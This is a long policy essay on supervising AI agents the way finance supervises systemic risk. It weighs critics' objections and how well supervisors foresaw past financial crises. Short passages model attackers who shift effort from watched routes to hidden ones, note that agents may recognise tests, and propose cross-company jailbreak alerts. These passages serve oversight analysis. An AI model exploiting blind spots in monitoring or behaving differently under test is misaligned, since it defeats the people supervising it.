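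Thierer's position is less absolute than those slogans. He told Congress that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. He would also let states punish harmful uses of AI under general laws. He opposes a new agency with broad powers to write rules. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses the White House's request that Congress rely on industry-led standards and existing regulators, which know their own sectors, instead of creating such a body.

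Existing regulators can extend their reach. Reed and colleagues describe British rules that will bring designated technology providers partly under financial regulation, because ordinary outsourcing rules do not adequately address many firms' dependence on the same providers. In Washington, FSOC's AI roundtables have also covered cybersecurity, which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026).

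If existing regulators oversaw AI agents, a model provider that served banks, hospitals and haulage firms might answer to three of them, each with data on only one sector. They would have to pool that data to see all three sectors together. A committee that did this would be a modest kind of ecosystem-level supervisor, so relying on existing regulators may still mean creating a version of the proposed supervisor.

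Liability would give firms such as the software company in the earlier example a reason to buy more protection. But proving where a failure began can be hard, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Even some opponents of a central supervisor have doubts about liability. Narayanan and Kapoor note that causes can be uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful technology, and the R Street Institute attacks one AI bill for its "open-ended liability provisions".

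Krier has a more radical idea, which builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle externalities through private bargains if bargaining were easy. It usually isn't, but Krier thinks AI agents could negotiate millions of small deals almost instantly. For example, a delivery truck's agent might pay residents whose agents signal that they want to avoid diesel fumes, or choose another route if the fee is too high.

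In the software company's case, each of the ten customers could offer up to 10 cents for another unit of protection. Their combined $1 and the company's own benefit of $1 would justify buying the amount of protection that is best for the group, the point where the next unit costs $2. But each customer would be tempted to let the other nine pay. None could make a sensible offer without knowing how easily a break-in would spread to it, and firms lack that information.

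Krier's plan would also add many connections between agents, and he expects many of those agents to be based on a few common models. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond to bargain with a factory. That could give poor residents real power, but it would also mean 10,000 agents acting together.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advocate resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm and keep working. For example, a model writing a persuasive email often cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so they would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work whether or not an AI wrote the message. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall how the software industry dealt with internet worms. Companies patched faster,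 improved browsers and operating systems, and paid people to report flaws, while access to computers stayed open. They admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites before the defenses caught up.

Many of their proposals would suit an ecosystem-level supervisor. They want early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which they consider worthwhile whatever happens to AI. More cautiously, they recommend open models, more competition between developers, and a diverse set of regulators that ideally compete with one another. An office that collected incident reports and published warnings would fit this program, but a single regulator in charge of everything would not.

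The weak point of relying on resilience is that legislators, agencies, hospitals, power companies and software firms would all have to act, and spare capacity cannot stop a cascade unless someone pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government is not known for organizing such efforts. They suspect this is partly why restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since a president can impose some of them alone.

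### Why agents have no equivalent of bank capital

Nagaraj and Lee make the most detailed argument against copying finance, though they support macroprudential rules for agents. They start from how bank capital works.

A bank expects to lose money on some of its loans every year. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount owed. On a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if that happens, the expected loss is $8,000. The bank covers expected losses through the interest it charges. Capital is for much worse years, and the international formula sizes it to cover losses up to a level they should exceed only once in a thousand years.

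Let X be the uncertain future value of what a bank holds, and let ρ(X) be the extra capital that would make its risk acceptable. If the bank adds m dollars of cash, then:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

If a bank needs $7 million of capital and adds $3 million, it needs only $4 million more. If it adds the full $7 million, so that m = ρ(X), the right-hand side becomes zero and it needs nothing more. Because a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, a supervisor can express a bank's safety as a single number. Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm caused by AI agents breaks this rule in three ways.

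An agent might cause several kinds of harm in one session, such as leaking a customer's records, sending money to the wrong account and breaking a reporting rule. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible rate for converting one kind of harm into another, and think a formula that included such a rate would hide a value judgment inside a constant. They overstate this a little, since courts and insurers price injuries and privacy breaches every day. Ordinary capital still works when an agent makes a bad trade and only money is lost.

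Safeguards against harm from agents also do not add up the way money does. Suppose a firm's agents would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards. Human review would prevent half of it, and a system for reversing actions would undo half of whatever remained. Either safeguard alone would remove 50 units, but together they would remove 75, because the second has only 50 units left to halve. Two $50 reserves, by contrast, always cover $100 of losses. Real safeguards are less predictable than those in this example, because a reviewer may be tired and a shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

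Irreversible harm is the hardest difference to get around. Nagaraj and Lee measure the severity of a harmful action as:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage. With a 90% chance of detection and an 80% chance of repair, ψ is 0.72, so 28% of the harm remains on average. If an agent has leaked a database to criminals, the chance of repair is zero, so ψ is zero and all the harm remains, however good the detection is.

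Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger version of this result. If a firm sets a strict enough limit on irreversible harm, it can meet that limit only through prevention, however much it spends on detection and repair. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the action before it takes effect. That assumption would not hold for a firm that made its agents wait for a person to approve every large payment, but the firm would lose some of the speed that made agents attractive.

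They therefore replace the single capital number with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. One firm might give its agents wide permissions and check them closely, while another gives them narrow permissions and checks them less. This leaves a supervisor with no equivalent of the buffer Malz describes in banking, which can add as much as 2.5 percentage points to the 7% of risk-weighted assets that a bank must always hold as capital.

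Other parts of bank supervision carry over better. Nagaraj and Lee compare the two fields practice by practice, and these are some of their results:

| Practice in banking | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for building, risk and audit | The same division of work | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
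| Independent challenge of models | Experts who attack the system to find flaws | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Activity records and tracking of model versions | Partly, because behavior changes and an agent may recognize a test |
| Reverse stress tests, which work backward from a failure to its causes | Search for conditions that would lead to catastrophe | Yes, and they matter more |
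| Diversification | Use of many agents | No, if the agents share a model |
| Capital | Permission limits, review, reversal and shutdown | No |

Most of these practices are microprudential, because a bank applies them to its own models. But the register of agents would provide the data for a search for common exposures.

### Attackers who adapt and a lender who cannot help

Unlike the recessions that threaten banks, attackers study defenses before they strike, and Nagaraj and Lee expect them to cause most of the worst harm by agents. A successful attack can at once raise the chance of a harmful action, hide the evidence and widen the agent's access. In one simulation, attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The average loss was also 2.1 times the product of the average probability, severity and reach of harm. The figures are illustrative, but they show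 how a supervisor could misjudge the danger by estimating each factor separately.

Attackers also shift their effort to routes that defenders cannot see. Suppose an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a watched route and a hidden one, and the two initially offer equal returns. Under one plausible assumption about how returns diminish in Nagaraj and Lee's model, if better detection halves the returns from the watched route, the hidden route's share of effort rises from 50% to 80%. Total harm falls by about 21%, but harm through the hidden route rises by about 26%. If the hidden route leads to irreversible harm, a supervisor could see fewer incidents while the worst risk grew. The effect would be weaker if attackers gave up when their returns fell, a possibility the model leaves out.

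Finance also has a lender of last resort. When frightened depositors demand their money from a sound bank, the central bank can lend it cash. Malz recalls the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot's rule that it should do so only against good collateral. Such lending works because depositors want cash and a central bank can create as much as they ask for. If a faulty model corrupts patient records in hundreds of hospitals, the hospitals need correct records, and no public body can create those on demand. A government could keep a backup model ready, but that would help only hospitals that had prepared to switch to it.

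Banks also have more time. According to *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, large banks must be able to survive 30 days of severe stress so that governments can coordinate their response. It suggests that a serious AI crisis would call for a response within a day, and warns that a hasty regulator could itself become a risk.

### What the supervisor would be trying to protect

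Paech concedes that digital regulators lack the shared goal that financial regulators have. This matters for two of Reed and colleagues' examples, in which agents at many firms might all make the same error about when to share personal data, or content-monitoring systems might all adopt the same mistaken view of what people may say. Governments might not agree that either was an error.

But macroprudential policy is less well defined in finance than this contrast suggests. Danielsson (2016), in *The fatal flaw in macropru*, points out that monetary policy has one measure (inflation), two well-understood tools and decades of research behind it, and he denies that macroprudential policy has the same legitimacy. Barwell (2021), in *No model and no loss function is not a recipe*, adds that macroprudential policy lacks both a reliable model of the financial system and a loss function, meaning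 a statement of how bad each outcome would be. He argues that it is hard to hold policymakers to account without clearer objectives. Malz finds it unclear whether they are supposed to smooth ordinary booms and busts or prevent rare crises.

Financial supervisors, then, agreed on the word "stability" without agreeing on how to measure it. An ecosystem-level supervisor would have a narrower job, which might allow a clearer goal. For example, a law might require that the failure of one model never stop more than 5% of deliveries to hospitals for longer than a day. People could at least check whether the supervisor had met that goal.

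The supervisor would still face trade-offs. Halting purchasing agents for an hour might spare hospitals a shortage but leave supermarkets with spoiled food, and somebody would have to decide which matters more. Paech recommends that countries make binding commitments to cooperate where their interests align and accept their differences elsewhere. He would also let each country attach conditions to market access to keep some leverage over foreign firms.

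### When watching the system is too weak

An ecosystem-level supervisor would mostly watch agents that companies had already deployed. If one of those agents helped someone make a biological weapon, a good record of how it happened would not undo the harm. People who worry most about catastrophes therefore tend to favor controls that apply before deployment.

The writer Derek Thompson makes a case of this kind, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe and dispute. Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, especially in hacking and biology. He believes this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He leaves the details open, but governments could require a license to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight models, whose files anyone can download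 and run. Even Narayanan and Kapoor see the appeal of this approach if AI becomes vastly more capable than people, because governments could then monitor the handful of organizations that had it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If AI advances that fast, a supervisor that learns from small failures might see too few of them before a very large one.

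Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such limits would not hold. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and open models trail the best ones by only months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to tighten its controls repeatedly. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat those controls, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in resilience. But a delay of a few months has some value, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

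### Taking the task and leaving the tools

Supporters of a macroprudential supervisor for AI agents can accept nearly everything Nagaraj and Lee say about capital. They can adopt finance's practice of watching the whole system without adopting its capital buffers, as Mendonca and Baily do when they replace capital with spare systems and limits on dependence.

Nagaraj and Lee do it too, mainly through prevention. A firm can set a hard limit on trade size at the point where orders leave its systems, remove an agent's access to live software, or never give the agent authority to make irrevocable payments. In their model, such measures reduce both the openings for an attack and the effort an attacker makes. Suppose firms remove half the openings for a catastrophic attack. The attacker now expects half the reward and makes half the effort, so the rate of successful attacks falls to a quarter of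 what it was. The model assumes that attackers adjust their effort in proportion to the reward, which a determined saboteur might not do.

Such limits would apply to individual firms, as in microprudential supervision, but setting them according to each firm's reach would still be a macroprudential task.

This reply limits the evidence available to both sides. If the supervisor regulates no capital, supporters cannot cite the success of bank capital as evidence for it, and opponents cannot count every failure of a bank buffer against it. The further the design moves from finance, the less evidence the record of finance provides either way. The supervisor would also need substitutes for a lender of last resort and a shared objective, since abandoning the financial tools provides neither.

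### Where the objections collide

The critics want such different things that their objections cannot simply be added together:

| Critic | Main objection | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Broad rules in advance stifle useful experiments | Existing laws and regulators, with federal oversight of frontier models |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Central control creates a single point of failure | Resilience, competition and several regulators |
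| Krier | Officials lack local knowledge | Bargaining between agents |
| Malz, on finance only | The tools demand too much knowledge and control | Better-capitalized banks and no bailouts |
| Nagaraj and Lee, who support macroprudential rules | Capital and monitoring cannot deal with irreversible harm | Compulsory prevention and less dependence on any one model |
| Thompson | AI develops dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw | Limits on what companies may release |

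The argument from local knowledge counts even more heavily against licensing than against an ecosystem-level supervisor, so a critic who wants licenses cannot use it. If officials cannot know enough to supervise agents that are already at work, they can hardly know enough to judge a model before anyone has used it.

The objection that bank-style capital buffers cannot undo some kinds of harm also applies to liability. Damages are paid after the harm, so they too work best when a court can price the harm and money can make up for it. The threat of damages can still encourage prevention, but it weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns.

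The two sides' policies would also have opposite effects on concentration. Licenses would probably leave fewer companies making powerful models, which would increase common exposure. Open models would give firms more choice, but would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable" and doubt that a compromise would work. But they think both sides could support transparency, incident reporting and early-warning systems. An office with only those duties would face much less opposition than one that could halt transactions or ban products.

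One consistent way to combine the objections is to hold that existing laws and resilience are enough for ordinary failures, that only strict limits will work for catastrophes, and that a macroprudential supervisor is therefore unnecessary for the first and useless for the second. But many failures fall between these two kinds. Suppose a model update led purchasing agents to buy all the surgical gloves on the market. Hospitals could restock within weeks, so the harm would be mostly reversible. Licensing would not have prevented it, because the model would have passed its tests. Each hospital's regulator would see a local shortage, and a lawyer would struggle to identify which of a thousand reasonable orders had caused it.

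## Do macroprudential supervisors see crises coming?

A supervisor with data from every hospital might have noticed the run on surgical gloves before the shelves were empty. Opponents of copying financial supervision doubt this, because financial officials have overlooked much bigger problems. The best-documented cases are the 2008 crisis, the British bond crisis of 2022 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In each case, someone had noticed part of the danger beforehand.

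Only the British case tested how well a macroprudential supervisor does its job. Governments created most of these supervisors after the 2008 crisis, so the crisis is evidence about their predecessors. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were doing microprudential work on a single firm.

### What the IMF told its members before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was one of those predecessors. It monitors the world economy and advises governments, but it can't give orders to banks. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2011) reviewed the warnings the IMF issued from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators found that the staff had mostly failed to identify the weaknesses that made the system fragile and tell member countries about them. They did not blame the staff for failing to predict the date or size of the crash.

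The IMF's regular report on financial stability had mentioned many of the relevant dangers, including complex investments bought with borrowed money and the movement of credit risk from banks to other firms. But it described them in general terms, without estimating the possible losses, and its overall forecast was optimistic. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, was more specific when he told a conference in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown crisis. The IMF put the speech on its website, but it had no effect on the staff's work program or main reports. Another team sketched what a systemic crisis might look like in a background paper for international talks in 2006 and 2007, but nobody followed that up either.

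The staff missed other risks altogether. They did not discuss the falling standards of American mortgage lenders until the crisis had started, and they never properly assessed what a large drop in house prices would do to banks. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF reasoned that a housing slowdown would probably do the financial sector little harm, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had sold many of their loans to investors. It left rich countries out of its exercise for finding vulnerable ones. It also warned repeatedly about a collapse of the dollar, but investors moved their money into dollars when the crisis came.

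The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, departments that worked in isolation, and a culture that discouraged dissent. Its evaluators acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight. Rajan himself had described the danger as improbable but very costly, and most of his colleagues seem to have noticed only that it was improbable.

### The 2022 gilt crisis

British pension schemes owe payments decades into the future, and those payments cost more in today's money when interest rates fall. Many schemes protect themselves through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy long-dated gilts (British government bonds) because gilts gain value when rates fall. The funds often borrow to buy more gilts.

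Suppose a fund buys £100 of gilts with £40 from pension schemes and £60 of borrowed money. If the price falls by 24%, the gilts are worth £76 and the fund still owes £60, which leaves it with £16. Its lenders want more collateral. If the pension schemes cannot send cash quickly, the fund has to sell gilts. When many funds do this at once, they cause a fire sale like that of the ten banks.

Thirty-year gilts fell by 24% in a few days in September 2022, after the government's budget plan made investors doubt its fiscal responsibility. Their yield, the interest rate implied by the price, rose by 1.3 percentage points, three times as much as in any comparable earlier episode. Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, reports that the funds faced about £66 billion of collateral demands. They seemed to need to sell at least another £50 billion of gilts in a market that normally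 traded £12 billion a day.

An account by Carolyn Wilkins, who was a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, shows that the committee had been examining the right risk. In November 2018 it published an assessment of borrowing outside the banks that covered LDI funds, and work that year examined the collateral demands that would follow a sudden one-point rise in interest rates. A rise of that size was severe by historical standards but smaller than the shock that came. The funds' own buffers typically covered a rise of about one point too. The exercise also left out pooled funds, which serve several pension schemes at once and held roughly 15% of LDI assets. It assumed that everyone affected could raise money in time, which many pooled funds could not do.

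The committee also had no direct way to make the funds safer. The Bank of England did not oversee pension funds, as Central Banking's *Gilts debacle exposes financial stability risks* points out. The committee recommended only in March 2023, after the crisis, that the pensions regulator set minimum levels of resilience for LDI funds and take on a continuing duty to consider financial stability. The IMF paper *Lessons from the United Kingdom's Liability-Driven Investment (LDI) Crisis* (Chen and Kemp, 2023) treats gaps in the monitoring of nonbanks as a problem for other countries and international bodies as well.

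Once the trouble started, the Bank acted quickly. It began buying gilts on September 28, five days after the budget announcement, and bought £19.3 billion in thirteen trading days. By mid-January it had sold them all. Wilkins considers this a success for the British framework, and it was a success as crisis management. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because the market needed rescuing only after supervisors had failed to make it safe.

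### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money there. It put much of that money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it that morning.

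In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weak management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only offered advice until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank's rating for that risk. They also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement on its wider management problems. The bank failed before they finished either.

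Supervisors saw the system-wide risk more clearly than the risk at this bank. The Federal Reserve review also records that by August 2022, officials planning the supervision of large banks had interest-rate risk on a watch list. Someone still had to connect that concern to this bank, which had been breaching its own long-term limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

The delay had fairly ordinary causes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, strong profits and the absence of losses reassured examiners about weak management. A larger team took over in 2021 but was reluctant to lower a rating that colleagues had confirmed a few months earlier. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the examiners had been assertive enough, but about compliance and governance rather than the risks that sank the bank. This is a little harsh,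 because some of the 31 findings did concern cash and interest rates. But the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, agreed that examiners should have looked much more closely at the effects of rising rates.

### Why forecasting is hard

Jon Danielsson, who criticizes macroprudential policy for its unclear goals, also doubts that anyone can forecast crises reliably. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. A macroprudential official may therefore see one crisis in a career, while a bank examiner sees thousands of late loan payments and can learn what usually comes before them.

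The details of crises also change each time, and officials often learn only afterwards which data they should have been collecting. The trouble came through packages of American mortgages in 2008 and through British pension funds in 2022. Danielsson and Uthemann trace all crises to the same three weaknesses, though: heavy borrowing, a rush to safety under stress, and markets so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they consider it almost axiomatic that crises happen where the authorities are not looking, because the authorities would otherwise have taken precautions.

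That last argument relies on a list of famous crises, which can't show how often supervisors succeed. If officials prevent the crises they foresee, the list will include only those they failed to foresee or failed to stop.

The third difficulty is feedback. Suppose a regulator discovers that banks tend to fail when overnight loans provide more than 30% of their funding, and bans them from exceeding that level. Banks could switch to two-day loans, which would make the ratio look safe but leave them about as fragile as before. The ratio would then no longer predict failures. Economists know versions of this problem as the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) points out that a forecasting system that learns from past behavior can break down once officials use it to control that behavior.

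Even ordinary forecasts get less accurate when the economy changes. *LGB+ (2026)* compared methods for forecasting six American economic series up to a year ahead, and most of the models that did well before the COVID pandemic did poorly after it. Those models had quarterly data going back to 1961, far more than anyone has on crises.

In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* (2020), law professors Dan Awrey of Cornell and Kathryn Judge of Columbia extend the complaint from forecasts to rules. They argue that officials usually write financial rules on the assumption that they understand the system, that it will stay much the same, and that they can predict how it will respond. In practice, business moves to where the rules are lighter. They cite a historian's count that eleven of the twelve American financial panics between 1819 and 2008 began among firms that did bank-like business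 outside the banking rules of their day.

Their remedy is to spend less effort perfecting rules in advance and more revising them. Britain's rulebook for banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017, and a longer rulebook is harder to revise. This is an argument for a different kind of supervisor, with authority to experiment and a duty to drop what fails, rather than for no supervisor at all.

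### Warning signs with a track record

One country has too few crises to learn from, but researchers can combine data from many. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) used data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They looked for three-year periods when lending to businesses had grown unusually fast and share prices had also risen fast, or when the same had happened with lending to households and house prices. The chance of a financial crisis within three years of such a boom was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither lending nor prices had been growing quickly.

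This is strong evidence against the view that crises come without warning. It also fits the 2008 crisis, which followed years of rising American house prices and mortgage debt. Still, about six in ten of these booms did not lead to a crisis within three years, so a supervisor who cracked down on all of them would have had to justify many interventions that seemed unnecessary.

The best-known early-warning indicator is the credit gap, which measures how far a country's private debt, relative to its economy, has risen above its long-run trend. *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) compared a range of indicators and found that the credit gap worked best for deciding when banks should build up extra capital. International standards now use it as a reference point. But the trend is hard to estimate in real time. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP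 Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself.

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when the thing it predicts is rare. Suppose crises follow in 4% of years, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also goes off in 20% of calm years. In 1,000 years of data, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
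|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No crisis | 192 | 768 | 960 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 224 alarms are right, or one in seven. The general formula, where p is the share of crisis years, h the share of crises caught and f the share of calm years with a false alarm, is:

chance that an alarm is right = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If crises happened in only one year out of 43, about 9% of the same indicator's alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms would raise that share considerably. If crises happened in 4% of years and false alarms in 5% of calm years, 40% of alarms would be right.

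An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose one alarm in seven is followed by a crisis, and a precaution costs $1 billion but saves $10 billion if the crisis comes. Taking it after seven alarms costs $7 billion and saves $10 billion on average. If the precaution cost $3 billion, taking it seven times would cost $21 billion and lose money. So weak indicators can justify asking for more data or slightly larger buffers, but rarely a drastic step such as stopping a whole line of business.

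### Predicting who will sell

Some recent research aims to predict what investors will do in a crisis, rather than when the next one will come. In *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, Clayton and Coppola (2026) trained a neural network on the holdings of investment funds and other nonbanks with nearly $40 trillion of assets. The model can treat two funds as similar if they hold similar assets. In periods of stress, it explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns across assets as traditional approaches did.

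In the most interesting test, a model trained on data ending in 2019 accurately predicted trading during the pandemic crash of early 2020 (Gilson, 2026, *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*). A pandemic is a very unusual trigger, so the result suggests that forced sales may follow familiar patterns even when their cause is new. This weakens Danielsson's point about uniqueness. A similar model could have helped the Bank of England find the most fragile gilt investors in 2022, though it could not have predicted the date of the budget.

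However, a prediction does not show what a policy would change. A model might correctly predict that a fund is about to sell without showing whether a loan would prevent the sale. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) call the choice between accurate forecasts and causal knowledge a possible "Faustian bargain", but conclude that each makes the other more useful.

Protection can also encourage people to take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. If investors know that the model will prompt a rescue of fragile assets, they may buy more of those assets. Others may move their risk to a part of the market that the model does not cover. In Clayton and Coppola's theoretical analysis, the predictions still help after investors adapt, because the regulator can target its measures more precisely. No central bank has yet tested this in practice, and Coppola himself thinks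 the method needs much more research.

### Protection without a forecast

The main reply is that a supervisor can make a system sturdier without knowing when trouble will come. Even Danielsson and Uthemann's argument supports this, because if every crisis involves heavy borrowing, limits on borrowing should soften most crises, whatever sets them off.

British banks faced the same jump in interest rates as the country's LDI funds and came through well. Wilkins gives much of the credit to rules that made all of them hold capital against interest-rate risk and keep enough cash-like assets for a period of heavy withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank was not subject to those liquidity requirements. British banks also relied less on uninsured deposits and on bonds they intended to hold to maturity, so the rules were not the only reason they fared better. According to the Federal Reserve's review, quoted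 in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient.

Setting a buffer isn't possible entirely without a forecast. Somebody has to choose the buffer's size, even if nobody has to predict the date of the shock. The LDI funds' buffers covered a one-point rise in interest rates, but they needed to cover a rise of 1.3 points. The Financial Policy Committee had been testing banks against higher interest rates since 2017, so it had at least guessed which sort of shock to prepare for.

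The pandemic was a broader test. In March 2020 the committee cut one of the capital buffers for British banks from 1% to zero, so that they could keep lending as they took losses. It had built up that buffer in ordinary times, without forecasting a pandemic. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2021), which sets international standards for banks, concluded in *Early Lessons from the Covid-19 Pandemic on the Basel Reforms* that higher capital and liquidity had helped banks absorb the shock. It also found signs that banks close to their required minimums lent less, so some buffers may have been harder to use than regulators had hoped.

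Governments were also paying wages and guaranteeing loans in 2020, which protected banks from many losses. The trouble was worse outside the banks. Investors rushed to sell American government bonds for cash that March, and central banks had to step in. Central Banking credits that experience with preparing central banks for the gilt crisis. The post-2008 rules had made banks safer, but much of the remaining risk was in firms that those rules did not cover.

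Studies across countries point to modest benefits. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017), in *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies*, examined 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Countries that used more macroprudential tools, such as limits on mortgages, generally had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The link was weaker in busts and in countries with open and highly developed financial systems, where borrowers could more easily go abroad. Governments often tighten these rules because credit is already growing fast, so a simple comparison may understate the effect. But slower credit growth is only a proxy for the supervisors' goal of fewer or milder crises.

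The longest record comes from *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021), which uses bank balance sheets from 17 countries going back to 1870. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a banking crisis, but they recovered faster afterwards. Banks may hold more capital when they are taking more risk, which would hide some of its benefit. Taken at face value, though, the result means that capital buffers do little to prevent crises but make them less harmful.

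Experts still disagree about whether the reforms as a whole made finance safer. Awrey and Judge believe that many of them helped, but note that one prominent measure of systemic risk was higher in late 2019 than at any time in the previous twenty years, including 2008. That measure relies on market prices and may be wrong, but it is still awkward that experts could not agree after a decade of reform.

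### What carries over to agents

The statistical evidence is the hardest part to apply to AI agents. Greenwood and colleagues had decades of data from 42 countries, including dozens of crises. Agent ecosystems have had no comparable crisis, so nobody can estimate the three numbers in the formula for an alarm's value: how often crises occur, what share of them an indicator would catch, and how often it would give a false alarm. Combining data from many countries would also help less than it does in finance, because firms in many countries run their agents on the same few models. If one faulty update affected fifty countries, the data would be closer to one observation than to fifty.

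Replaying or simulating agents might make up for some of the missing history. Meanwhile, a supervisor would have to choose indicators by reasoning about how failures could spread.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, has the most detailed proposal for such indicators. It covers the models that AI companies use for their own research and production, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. Mehta would give each model a score:

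effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. An index based on the growth of these scores across the leading companies would then serve the same purpose as the credit gap. When the index rose quickly, a public coordinator would have to consider stricter safeguards and explain its decision.

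Because the scales are relative, they can miss growth that all companies share. Suppose every company doubled the reach of its models in a year without using more computing power. Each model's reach relative to the leader's would stay the same, so neither R nor the score would change, although a failure could now affect twice as many systems. Mehta adds some faster signals, including results from tests of dangerous capabilities and of agents' skills, which might catch part of this growth, but an absolute measure of reach would be safer.

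Other parts of the proposal need no crisis history. Mehta suggests an alert when the same kind of jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, works at two or more companies within a set period. That would be direct evidence of a common exposure. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy (2026)* similarly argues for measuring how closely trading funds' positions or forecasting errors move together, because a cap on the sector's size could push the remaining funds onto the same platform. This measure is close to the correlation r in the earlier formula for a fleet's losses. But the paper finds that similarity causes harm only in periods of stress, so a supervisor who measured r in calm months might be badly misled.

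Mehta concedes that banking needed decades of reporting before anyone could measure the connections between large banks, and that the equivalent measures for AI do not yet exist. AI capabilities also change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years. He acknowledges the objection that ratios and buffers could make AI oversight look rigorous and so give false assurance. In reply, he proposes testing the measures in exercises before relying on them. Exercises can show whether a warning reaches the right people quickly, but not how often a real crisis follows a warning.

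Buffers that need no forecast look more promising. For AI agents, these would be spare capacity rather than bank capital. The gilt crisis shows how hard it is to decide how large to make them. Officials chose a one-point shock because it looked severe by historical standards, but agents have no comparable history. A supervisor could instead work backwards from the harm. If a hospital can manage for two days without automated purchasing, it needs a way to restore purchasing within two days, whatever caused the outage. This sets the recovery time, but the supervisor would still have to guess how many hospitals might need help at once.

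Supervisors of AI agents may also need to act faster than financial supervisors have. The Bank of England made its first purchases five days after the budget. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress some financial crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours. In a crisis that fast, a warning that officials must discuss before acting would be useless, which strengthens the case for a crisis plan like the one Paech's work suggests.

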